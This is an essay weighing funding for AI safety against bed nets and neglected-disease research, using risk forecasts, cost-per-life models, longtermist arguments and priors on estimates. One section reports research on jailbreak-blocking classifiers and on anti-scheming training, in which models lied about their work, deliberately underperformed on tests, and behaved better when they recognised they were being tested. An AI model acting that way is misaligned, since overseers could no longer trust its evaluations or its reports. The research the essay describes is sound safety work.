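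The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since improved faster than the participants expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did, and so to expect more of the risk to fall within the lifetimes of people now alive. It is weaker evidence about the total risk, because forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve could still be right about whether it would kill everyone.

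### How the answer moves with each input

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and the world will spend $10 billion on AI safety before the danger arrives. Suppose also that each doubling of this total removes 5% of the risk. Under these assumptions, an extra $1 million is 0.000144 of a doubling and would remove 0.00072% of the risk. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by 3.6 in ten million and save about 2,900 expected lives, at about $350 each.

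| Change to the example | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- |
| No change | $350 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 9% | $190 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 0.38% | $4,600 |
| Each doubling removes 0.5% of the risk | $3,500 |
| Each doubling removes 0.05% of the risk | $35,000 |
| Total spending reaches $100 billion | $3,500 |
| The catastrophe kills half of humanity | $690 |
| Chance is 0.38% and each doubling removes 0.5% | $46,000 |

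The effect of doubling AI safety funding is more uncertain than the probability of catastrophe, though people argue most about the probability. Published estimates of the probability differ by a factor of about 25, while the effect of a doubling could easily vary by a factor of 100, and there is no survey or track record to narrow that range. Even a donor who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% probability gets a cost per life saved close to that of bed nets if a doubling removes 5% of the risk. A donor who puts the probability at 9% but thinks a doubling removes only 0.05% of the risk would pay about $19,000 per life saved, and should prefer the nets.

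### Projects that do nothing or backfire

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published estimates by Laura Duffy that allow for failure and harm. She described twelve ways that a $100 million project to reduce existential risk might turn out. The scenarios cover existential risk in general, not just AI. For each one she set the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the benefit, and how large the harm would be relative to that benefit if the project backfired.

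| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that the effect is good | Points of risk removed per $1 billion, if good | Expected points removed per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.0015 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.008 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.016 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.072 | 844 |
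| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.069 | 806 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 10 | 5.67 | 67,125 |
| Bed nets | — | — | — | — | 19 |

In scenario 1, the project has no effect 80% of the time, helps 11% of the time and does harm 9% of the time. Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, though the project usually works in scenario 7 and usually achieves nothing in scenario 9. Duffy considers scenario 11 implausible because no researcher expects such large reductions for so little money.

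In Duffy's model, a project has to cut risk by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. She treats any difference smaller than tenfold as a rough tie because the inputs are so uncertain. Her DALY figures count everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected risk reductions cost about $8,300 per life saved in scenario 1, $1,600 in scenario 3 and $170 in scenario 7. Bed nets are more cost-effective than AI safety only in scenario 1, the most cautious of the three.

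Duffy lists several assumptions that favour risk reduction. Every scenario has a positive expected value, and the harm from a project that backfires never exceeds the benefit from one that succeeds. She also thinks the chances of having any effect are fairly high, even in the cautious scenarios.

The cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities released later in 2023 assumes a lower chance of an effect. This public calculator compares projects in health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations. For each one, it also randomly selects whether the project works, fails or backfires, counting failure as zero and backfiring as a negative result.

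The default example for AI is a project costing $8 billion to $28 billion, with a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. That leaves a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. The project still averts 154 DALYs per $1,000 on average, about seven times the model's figure for GiveWell's minimum standard, although more than 99.6% of the simulations show no benefit or harm at all. (Even a project that lowers the risk makes no difference in a simulation where the catastrophe would not have happened.)

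The estimate of 154 DALYs per $1,000 depends on the model's default horizon of a thousand years. In an extinction, people now alive would lose perhaps 40 years each, about 4% of the total loss if humanity would otherwise last the full period at its present size. Counting only their years would reduce the estimate to around 6 DALYs per $1,000, below the GiveWell standard of 21. This conversion is rough because some of the benefit comes from preventing smaller catastrophes.

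One user of the model found it absurd that more than $8 billion would have only a 3% chance of success. A member of the team replied that the technical problem may be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that others will solve it without the donor. Even if its difficulty is somewhere in between, somebody has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. The team member accepted that the chance of having some effect might be higher, since a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", but said the chance that the effect is good should then be lower.

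### The value of one career

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania worked out in 2026 how much good one more AI safety researcher would do, measured in donations to GiveWell's charities. The inputs were meant to be cautious:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.
2. Each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of that risk. The student took this from a suggestion in an online discussion and found no empirical basis for it.
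3. The student graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until AI can do the job. Junior researchers produce less than average, so this adds 1.7 years of average output to a field total of about 15,000 years.
4. There is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have done the work.
5. About 90 billion people are at stake, most of them not yet born.
6. GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000.

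The result was $13.6 million over the career. The student then reduced the value of bed nets by about a quarter, mostly because AI might soon solve the problems that GiveWell's charities address. Matching the career would therefore take donations of about $5.1 million a year, or about $2.5 million a year using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

Most of this value belongs to future people. Replacing the 90 billion with the 8 billion now alive lowers the $13.6 million to $1.2 million. The student also seems to have confused average and marginal value. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling, and carrying this through the rest of the calculation gives 147 lives among people now alive, worth about $590,000 at $4,000 each. That is about half of $1.2 million. Dividing the effect of about three doublings equally among all the years of research would produce a gap of this size,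 because it gives the newest researcher the same credit as the first.

At $250,000 a year, the career would cost $900,000, or about $6,100 per life saved. Based on the student's inputs, funding one more junior researcher does slightly less good for people alive today than buying bed nets.

A simpler model from 2023 gives a far higher answer. It assumes that 350 people worked in the field at the time and that a workforce of 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of risk, with logarithmic returns. One more career then lowers the risk by 49 in a million, which saves about 390,000 present lives. This is more than 2,600 times the figure of 147, and the gap is the product of three differences between the estimates. The amount of risk removed by a given percentage increase in effort accounts for a factor of about 32, the size of the field that the new researcher joins for a factor of 25, and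 the chance that someone else would have done the same work for a factor of 3.3. The field has grown a great deal since 2023, so the simpler model's estimate is out of date even if its other assumptions are right.

### What a government should pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore future generations. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on lowering people's risk of death. Officials use the same method to decide whether a road safety measure is worth its cost.

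*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies their method to the superforecasters' figures. With a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about 1.5 million Americans would die in expectation. Removing 1% of that risk would save 15,000 of them. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $105 billion, or $10.5 billion after discounting at 3% a year. The US government should therefore be willing to pay up to that discounted amount for this 0.0038-percentage-point reduction. The calculation uses population projections for 2100, so it includes many people who are not alive yet.

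In the discussion of Lifland's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a cut of one percentage point would pass an American cost-benefit test at any cost below $16.5 trillion. At $165 billion, the benefits would be 100 times the cost. These figures imply a benefit of 3.3 million American lives, valued at $5 million each.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones notes that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. He also compares AI with COVID-19, when the country gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and AI safety, with diminishing returns to safety spending. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP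 a year can be justified without giving future generations any weight. But he has to assume how effective the spending is, and if it barely lowers the risk, the right amount is close to zero.

A project can be worth funding for a government and still be a poor choice for a donor. If AI safety saved one life per $1 million, it would be good value for a government that values each life at $7 million, but a donor could save 200 children with the same money by funding bed nets. Todd calculates that cutting the risk by one percentage point would beat GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. With the benchmark of $5,000 per life, the threshold is $400 billion.

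### Whether safety research changes outcomes

Some recent safety methods clearly work on present systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters trained to check what users ask an AI model and what it answers. In a large set of synthetic attacks, the filters cut the share that got the model to give forbidden help, for example with chemical weapons, from 86% to 4.4%. They made the model refuse only slightly more harmless requests, but increased the computing needed to run it by about 24%.

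In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from secretly breaking rules, such as by lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. In one OpenAI model, such covert behaviour fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement. The model may therefore behave differently in real use.

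These experiments measure misbehaviour in a test. To work out how much a method changes the chance of a catastrophe, a donor also has to estimate whether companies will adopt it and whether it will still work on much more capable systems. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Methodology* that its 2026 model relies on an uncertain assumption about how much specific projects reduce extinction risk. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation also gives the speculative nature of many AI projects as one reason not to put its whole fund into AI.

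A donor can still ask what a particular project would need to achieve. Suppose the risk is 3% and a $10 million research programme might produce a method that removes 1% of that risk. To match bed nets, the programme would have to save 2,000 lives in expectation, which means raising the chance of a working, widely used method by 1 in 1,200. Evidence on present models cannot show whether the increase would be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, even for a team whose good results make 1 in 1,200 seem easy to reach. The programme would beat bed nets only in the first case.

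### How safety work could do harm

If the $10 million programme had a 1 in 1,200 chance of success and an equal chance of adding as much risk as success would remove, its expected value would be zero.

The most common worry is that safety research speeds up AI development. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and the income pays for more powerful models. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made chatbots such as ChatGPT useful to the public. Defenders of this work reply that companies had strong reasons to find the method anyway, and that researchers needed models that follow instructions to study harder safety problems.

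Safety work can also create false confidence. If a weak safety method passes a company's tests, the company might release a system it would otherwise have held back. Critics of the student's estimate add that research on current models may draw people away from problems that will appear only in much more capable ones. Rethink Priorities warns that one badly handled policy campaign can damage related efforts. It thinks this concern is greatest for AI funders because many groups try to influence the same governments.

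Let g be the chance that a project's effect is good, and m the size of the harm if it backfires, as a multiple of the benefit if it succeeds. The project is worth doing only if

m < g ÷ (1 − g)

If the effect has a 90% chance of being good, the harm has to be nine times as large as the benefit to cancel it. At 70%, the figure in the cross-cause model, it has to be 2.3 times as large, and at 55%, 1.2 times. Duffy capped this ratio of harm to benefit, m, at 1, so none of her scenarios has a negative expected value. A donor who thinks that speeding up AI by a few months does more harm than a typical safety paper does good could reasonably choose a higher m, which would make several of Duffy's scenarios worse than doing nothing.

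One critic advised the student not to start a career in AI safety without a theory of why earlier safety work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it. The critic thought developing one would be more useful than adjusting the numbers in the model. A donor can apply the same advice by looking at what AI developers would gain from a project. Work on making AI models more helpful has an obvious commercial use, while testing a finished model for dangerous abilities speeds up development much less.

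### The sceptics' case and the replies

Lifland doubts that the first $1 billion spent on AI safety was necessarily very cost-effective, because the field has no settled theory or methods and so may not have had any easy opportunities for progress. He is also unsure whether past efforts, apart from bringing people into the field, did more good than harm. Another participant in the discussion accepts that the first point may be right but still expects roughly logarithmic returns, perhaps even increasing ones for the first $100 million.

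Todd, who thinks AI safety and similar work deserve far more money, gives diminishing returns as a different reason for doubt. Reducing existential risk by the first percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would be more than 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The next point might cost over $100 billion, which would be about twice as cost-effective or less. Todd concluded that reducing existential risk is a contender for the top cause even if only present people count, but not clearly the best.

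Supporters reply that the break-even point is very low. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, $1 billion only has to remove one two-thousandth of it. The student argued that to reject AI safety, someone would have to believe several sceptical claims at once, such as that the risk is below 0.38%, that the research achieves almost nothing and that a new recruit is easy to replace. This argument is plausible when 90 billion people are at stake. With only the 8 billion now alive, the same calculation gives about $6,100 per life, so any one of those beliefs would leave AI safety well behind bed nets. Changing one input can also favour AI safety, since at the AI researchers' median risk of 5%, the cost falls to about $900 per life.

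## Whose lives count, and for how much

Most of the value in the student's estimate of an AI safety career came from people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the most important feature of present actions is their effect on the far future.

### The argument from future generations

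Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way could hold 10²³, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

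Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, turned the argument into a comparison with bed nets. It has three premises:

1. A life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and a world with more happy people in it is better.
2. The expected number of future people is very large.
3. People can now change the chance that those future people will exist, or how well they will live, and the effect will last.

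Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting effect, since humanity would not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that chance by one hundredth. Each $1 billion then lowers the risk by one in 100,000. The table shows what this means for each $100. The row for people now alive was calculated for this report.

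| Who counts | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety |
| --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ future people (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ future people (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ future people (Earth only, for a million years) | 100 |
| 8 billion people now alive | 0.008 |
| Bed nets, for comparison | 0.025 |

Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard evidence supports their figures for AI. When they were writing, Open Philanthropy spent less than $30 million a year on AI safety, and its successor gave about 14 times as much in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar might now achieve a fourteenth as much. That would still leave about seven lives per $100 on the smallest estimate of the number of future lives, nearly 300 times the figure for bed nets. Adjusting the cost of safety work alone is therefore unlikely to defeat the argument, and most critics attack its premises.

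### Discounting the future

Someone can reject equal weight for future people by applying a rate of pure time preference, which makes a benefit count for less just because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now.

Most moral philosophers think that when a death happens, like where it happens, doesn't affect how bad it is. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% agreed with a zero discount rate for time alone. Some philosophers instead defend partiality, the view that people may care more about their contemporaries, as parents do about their own children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of partiality would outweigh numbers like those in the table.

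### Whether creating people does any good

A more common objection is that future people matter if they will exist, but we have no reason to bring them into existence. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born have lost nothing, so failing to create them wrongs no one. This view removes nearly all the value in the table's first three rows.

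AI risk still matters on views that give no weight to future people, because a catastrophe would kill people who are already alive. *Ethics of existential risk* says extinction could be among the worst things imaginable even on these views. Preventing it would save people alive today, as bed nets do, so the two can be compared by cost per year of life saved. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, put the cost of reducing extinction risk at about $9,200 per year of life, more than 100 times the benchmark of $83. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over a century, so anyone who expects a larger risk from AI soon would get a much lower cost.

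Person-affecting views also differ on who counts. On some versions, only people alive now count, so a catastrophe in 2100 matters little because most of them will be dead by then. Other versions include everyone who will exist regardless of what the donor does.

The strict version is awkward for disease research too. Malaria kills mostly young children, and a vaccine that takes 12 years to develop would protect children not yet born. A donor who counts only people now alive should give that vaccine almost no credit for saving young children, and should prefer bed nets or a diagnostic test that could be ready soon. A person-affecting donor can count the vaccine's full benefits only by including people who will be born later.

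Greaves and MacAskill add that many individuals could still exist after an AI catastrophe. A dictator might use AI to take permanent control, or an AI system might rule over a large population of people or conscious machines. In these cases, a future population would exist with or without safety work, but its members would have better lives with it. This reply works on "wide" person-affecting views, which allow comparisons between populations made up of different individuals, but not on "narrow" views, which rule out such comparisons.

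### When present people have more to gain

The usual figure of 40 years lost per person assumes that life expectancy stays roughly as it is. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what happens if AI far more capable than humans could stop ageing. He supposes that everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the system kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when

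(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

Average life expectancy rises from 40 to 140 years even at a 90% risk that everyone dies at once, so the average can hide a terrible gamble. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom's later models account for people's reluctance to risk their lives for an unlikely gain, and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In most of these models, the best delay is no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

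For a donor, Bostrom's assumptions make safety research more valuable and delay more harmful. Making a launch one percentage point safer gives each living person 14 more years of life on average, compared with 0.4 years if lifespans don't change. But about 170,000 people die every day, so delaying a cure for ageing by one year would mean about 62 million more deaths. A donor who wants to create as many future lives as possible would accept that delay for a tiny gain in safety, while one who cares only about people now alive might fund technical safety research and oppose a long pause.

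### If the risk never falls

The premise that the future is very large conflicts with another belief that many longtermists hold, that existential risk is high. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows this with a simple model. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

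v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

In Thorstad's model, an existential risk of 20% per century makes the future worth only four centuries. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, assumes 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each. For the future to be worth that many centuries in Thorstad's model, the risk would have to be about 0.01% per century.

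Now suppose a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged:

1. The chance of extinction this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by fr.
2. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these are worth v ÷ r.
3. The expected gain is therefore fr × v ÷ r = fv.

Removing a given fraction of this century's extinction risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk means that the donor prevents more danger, but also that the people saved will probably face extinction soon afterwards, and these two effects cancel out. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2% per century. If the donor removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, the work is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth half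 a century if the risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

A gain of fv is still large compared with bed nets. If the population stays at 8 billion, a century contains 800 billion years of life. At $83 per DALY, $1 billion spent on nets averts about 12 million DALYs. The same amount spent on AI safety would match this if it removed 0.0015% of the century's total existential risk. Thorstad's result takes away the overwhelming advantage longtermists claim for their cause, but it doesn't show that disease research is better. He accepts that some work to reduce existential risk may still be very valuable.

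If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk is worth more, but it is still worth less when the risk is higher. Suppose the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fv ÷ r, where v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. A 10% cut is worth 50 centuries like the present one if the risk is 0.2%, but half a century if it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20% in each, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

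In a later paper, Thorstad objects to estimates like Bostrom's that treat all future risk as a single total. According to a summary of *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, small cuts in that total require enormous cuts in the risk per century. For example, if the chance of surviving a billion years rises by one percentage point, it must end up at 1% or more, which requires an average risk per century below about one in two million.

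### If the risk falls after a dangerous period

The main reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". New technology has made extinction possible, but people may learn to control it, after which the risk would stay low. If the danger lasts N centuries, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

where S is the value of the safe future that follows. The left-hand part is never more than fv. In the right-hand part, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

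| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk can be very valuable, but only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Greater wisdom and international cooperation would help, but he sees no evidence that they could cut the risk a thousandfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from technology, which creates new risks as societies grow richer. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile AI system.

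Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for AI safety, that well-controlled AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing other threats. If so, preventing an AI catastrophe would also lower later risks, and safety work would be worth far more than fv. This depends on somebody building such a system and on its protection lasting.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, objects that engineers often cut failure rates by factors this large, as they have for aircraft. But aircraft engineers could learn from past failures, which is impossible when the failure is extinction.

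The 10% cut can be valuable even if a donor doubts that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk drops. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against someone who thinks a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely.

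### Priority for people who are worse off

Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. This view, called prioritarianism, favours neglected disease research because people with these diseases are mostly poor, and diseases such as mycetoma also disable them and cut them off from work and family. A donor can apply the view by giving more weight to each year of healthy life gained by someone who is worse off.

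Giving extra weight to the lives of the poor strengthens the case for disease research by less than the full weight, because an AI catastrophe would kill the poor as well. Suppose that each year of life counts ten times as much for the poorest tenth of humanity as for everyone else. The average weight across all people is then 1.9, so a year gained by a malaria patient in the poorest tenth counts about 5.3 times as much as an average year lost in an extinction.

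This could decide a close comparison. In the earlier example where AI safety saves a life for $350, it costs about $9 per year of life, compared with about $110 for malaria research. A relative weight of 5.3 would not close that gap, but 13 would. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, a malaria patient's life would have to count 4,000 times as much as a future person's for bed nets to be as cost-effective as AI safety. Future people may be richer, which would lower their priority, but those living under a permanent AI dictatorship could be among the worst off.

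### Justice in research funding

Because companies invest where buyers have more money, a mild illness in a rich country can attract more research than a fatal one in a poor country. One can object to this without believing that research on neglected diseases is the cheapest way to save lives. Governments in rich countries support the patent system that encourages this pattern, and their citizens get most of the new medicines. On this view, rich countries owe poor patients a fairer share of research, and paying for it would correct an injustice rather than be an act of generosity.

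The argument applies most directly to governments and drug companies. A private donor may also feel bound by it, but it doesn't establish how much to give or that research is the best remedy. A child who dies because nobody delivered a $7 course of medicine has suffered from the same lack of purchasing power.

AI safety advocates can also appeal to justice. AI companies expose everyone to the risk of catastrophe, including people in poor countries who had no say in the decision and will get little of the profit. Someone moved by this argument might favor laws that make the companies pay for safety over donations that spare them the cost.

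### People who are certain to suffer

Malaria will kill hundreds of thousands of people next year, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Some philosophers argue that a large benefit to one person can outweigh tiny benefits to any number of others. In GiveWell's Nigerian example, malaria medicine lowers each child's risk of death by about 1 in 400. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers each living person's risk by 1 in 100,000. No individual therefore has nearly as strong a claim to AI safety spending as each of those children has to the medicine.

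Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse people from voting or cutting their carbon emissions, since each act gives any other person only a tiny benefit. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. This exception supports treatment more than research, because doctors can identify the patients who need a drug today but not those who will need one in 2040. It supports research most strongly when people already have a disease that no existing drug can treat and a new one could reach them in time.

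The comparison also depends on whether a donor judges people's claims to aid before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, each person has only a small chance of benefiting from AI safety work. But if a catastrophe happened, everyone who died would have as strong a complaint as a child who died of malaria.

### An infant's death and an adult's

Disease research also raises the question of how to compare deaths at different ages. Suppose two vaccine projects have the same cost and chance of success. One would prevent the deaths of 10,000 infants, who would each otherwise lose 60 years of healthy life. The other would prevent the deaths of 15,000 adults, who would each otherwise lose 35.

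| How the donor counts a death | Infant vaccine | Adult vaccine | Better project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every death counts equally | 10,000 deaths | 15,000 deaths | Adult vaccine |
| By years of healthy life lost | 600,000 years | 525,000 years | Infant vaccine |
| By years lost, with an infant's years at half weight | 300,000 years | 525,000 years | Adult vaccine |

An infant's death might be given less weight because an infant has no plans and little psychological connection to the adult it would become, or more weight because the infant has had the least life so far. Early versions of the Global Burden of Disease study gave the most weight to years lived in young adulthood, when other people depend on a person most. Editions since 2010 have counted every year equally. The choice of weights can change how projects rank, because malaria kills mostly young children and tuberculosis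 mostly adults.

Age weights also affect the comparison with AI safety, since extinction would kill mainly older children and adults. If each year of life counts equally, $1 billion spent on AI safety must lower the risk of extinction by 0.00375 percentage points to match bed nets. If the years of the young children whom nets save count half as much, the required reduction falls to about 0.0019 points.

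### Which cause each view favours

The thresholds in the table compare AI safety with bed nets at $5,000 per life, close to the central estimate for malaria research. A donor unsure which view is right may have reason to divide the budget.

| Moral view | Cause it favours | Empirical assumptions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All lives count equally, and creating happy people is good | AI safety, by a huge margin | Safety work lowers today's risk, the danger ends within a few centuries, and later risk is very low |
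| The same view, with a constant risk in every century | AI safety, by a smaller margin | $1 billion removes more than 0.0015% of this century's existential risk |
| Only people now alive count | AI safety or fast-acting health work | AI safety wins if $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction in the near future by more than 0.00375 percentage points |
| Only people now alive count, and AI could greatly extend their lives | AI safety, but not a long pause | AI can stop ageing, and safety work makes a good outcome more likely without much delay |
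| Benefits count for less the later they come | AI safety or disease research | AI safety wins only if a catastrophe is likely soon and present work can prevent it cheaply |
| The worst off have priority | Disease research | The extra weight for patients is larger than any advantage AI safety has in years of life saved per dollar |
| Research should follow need, not purchasing power | Disease research | Patients suffer because no good product exists, and a new one would reach them |
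| Large benefits to individuals outrank small cuts in everyone's risk | Disease research, if patients already need the product | The product is likely to work in time, and AI safety spending changes each person's risk very little |

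## Weighing firm evidence against uncertain estimates

Neglected disease research has less certain results than bed nets, which researchers have tested in trials, but more certain results than AI safety. Donors often see a choice between proven health work and speculative AI work, which overstates the certainty of disease research. Past drugs and vaccines give donors some record of success and failure, but nobody knows whether the next grant will produce a new drug or vaccine. In AI safety, researchers can repeat an experiment on how often a model secretly breaks rules, but they cannot rerun history to measure how often a safety method prevents a catastrophe.

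### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, argued that donors should not take rough estimates at face value, even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. He made this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In one of his examples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Comparing only the two figures would lead the person to let the child drown.

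Karnofsky proposes starting with a prior, meaning what one would expect of a project before seeing the estimate. The estimate should then change that expectation only as much as its reliability justifies. Similarly, a beer-rating website added ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with a hundred would score 4.88.

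Charities have no such count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of the prior and the likely error in the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then

adjusted estimate = prior + (estimate − prior) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is that of the error. If s and e are equal, the adjusted estimate is halfway between the prior and the original estimate.

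Projects can differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms. On a log10 scale, a project as good as the prior scores 0, one ten times better scores 1, and one a thousand times better scores 3. Suppose s is 0.5, so that about 95% of projects are no more than ten times better or worse than the prior. A donor then compares two invented projects:

1. A disease project looks 10 times as good as the prior, with an error of 0.5. (Dalton's range for the whole disease field implies an error of about this size.) The formula gives 1 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, or about 3 times the prior.
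2. An AI safety project looks 1,000 times as good as the prior, with an error of 1.5, so the true figure could easily be hundreds of times higher or lower. The formula gives 3 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.3, or about 2 times the prior.

The AI project looked a hundred times better than the disease project, but after the adjustment it looks slightly worse. With a wider prior, it looks better again.

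| Spread of the prior (s) | Disease project, median | AI project, median | Disease project, mean | AI project, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 11 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 32 | 14 | 620 |

All the results are multiples of the prior's median. The means are higher than the medians because a project can turn out far better than expected. A donor who maximises expected value should use the means. The AI project overtakes the disease project at a spread of about 0.87 if the donor compares medians, but at 0.59 using means. In the last row, about 85% of the AI project's mean comes from an 8% chance that it is more than 1,000 times as good as the prior's median.

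### Choosing the prior

Much therefore depends on how widely a donor thinks projects vary, and there is no agreed way to estimate this variation. A donor could compare an AI safety project with other AI projects, with all scientific research or with all charities. Karnofsky admitted that he could not usefully state his own prior. He thought intuition drew on more information than any formula, although he recognised that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like.

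In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, David Barry showed how much the assumed spread of cost-effectiveness among charities matters. He took an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis save a life for $100, and assumed that this figure was typical of the best 5% of such charities. If the middle 95% of charities span a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, an ordinary one saves a life for about $260. If they span a ten-thousandfold range, the figure is about $4,500. In this calculation, a wider spread raises the ordinary charity's cost per life because Barry fixed the $100 estimate near the top of the range.

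Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but disputed the shape of the prior distribution. Some health programmes do harm, and others save more money than they cost, so neither fits a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The shape matters most for extreme claims, because a bell curve assigns almost no probability to a project being thousands of times better than usual.

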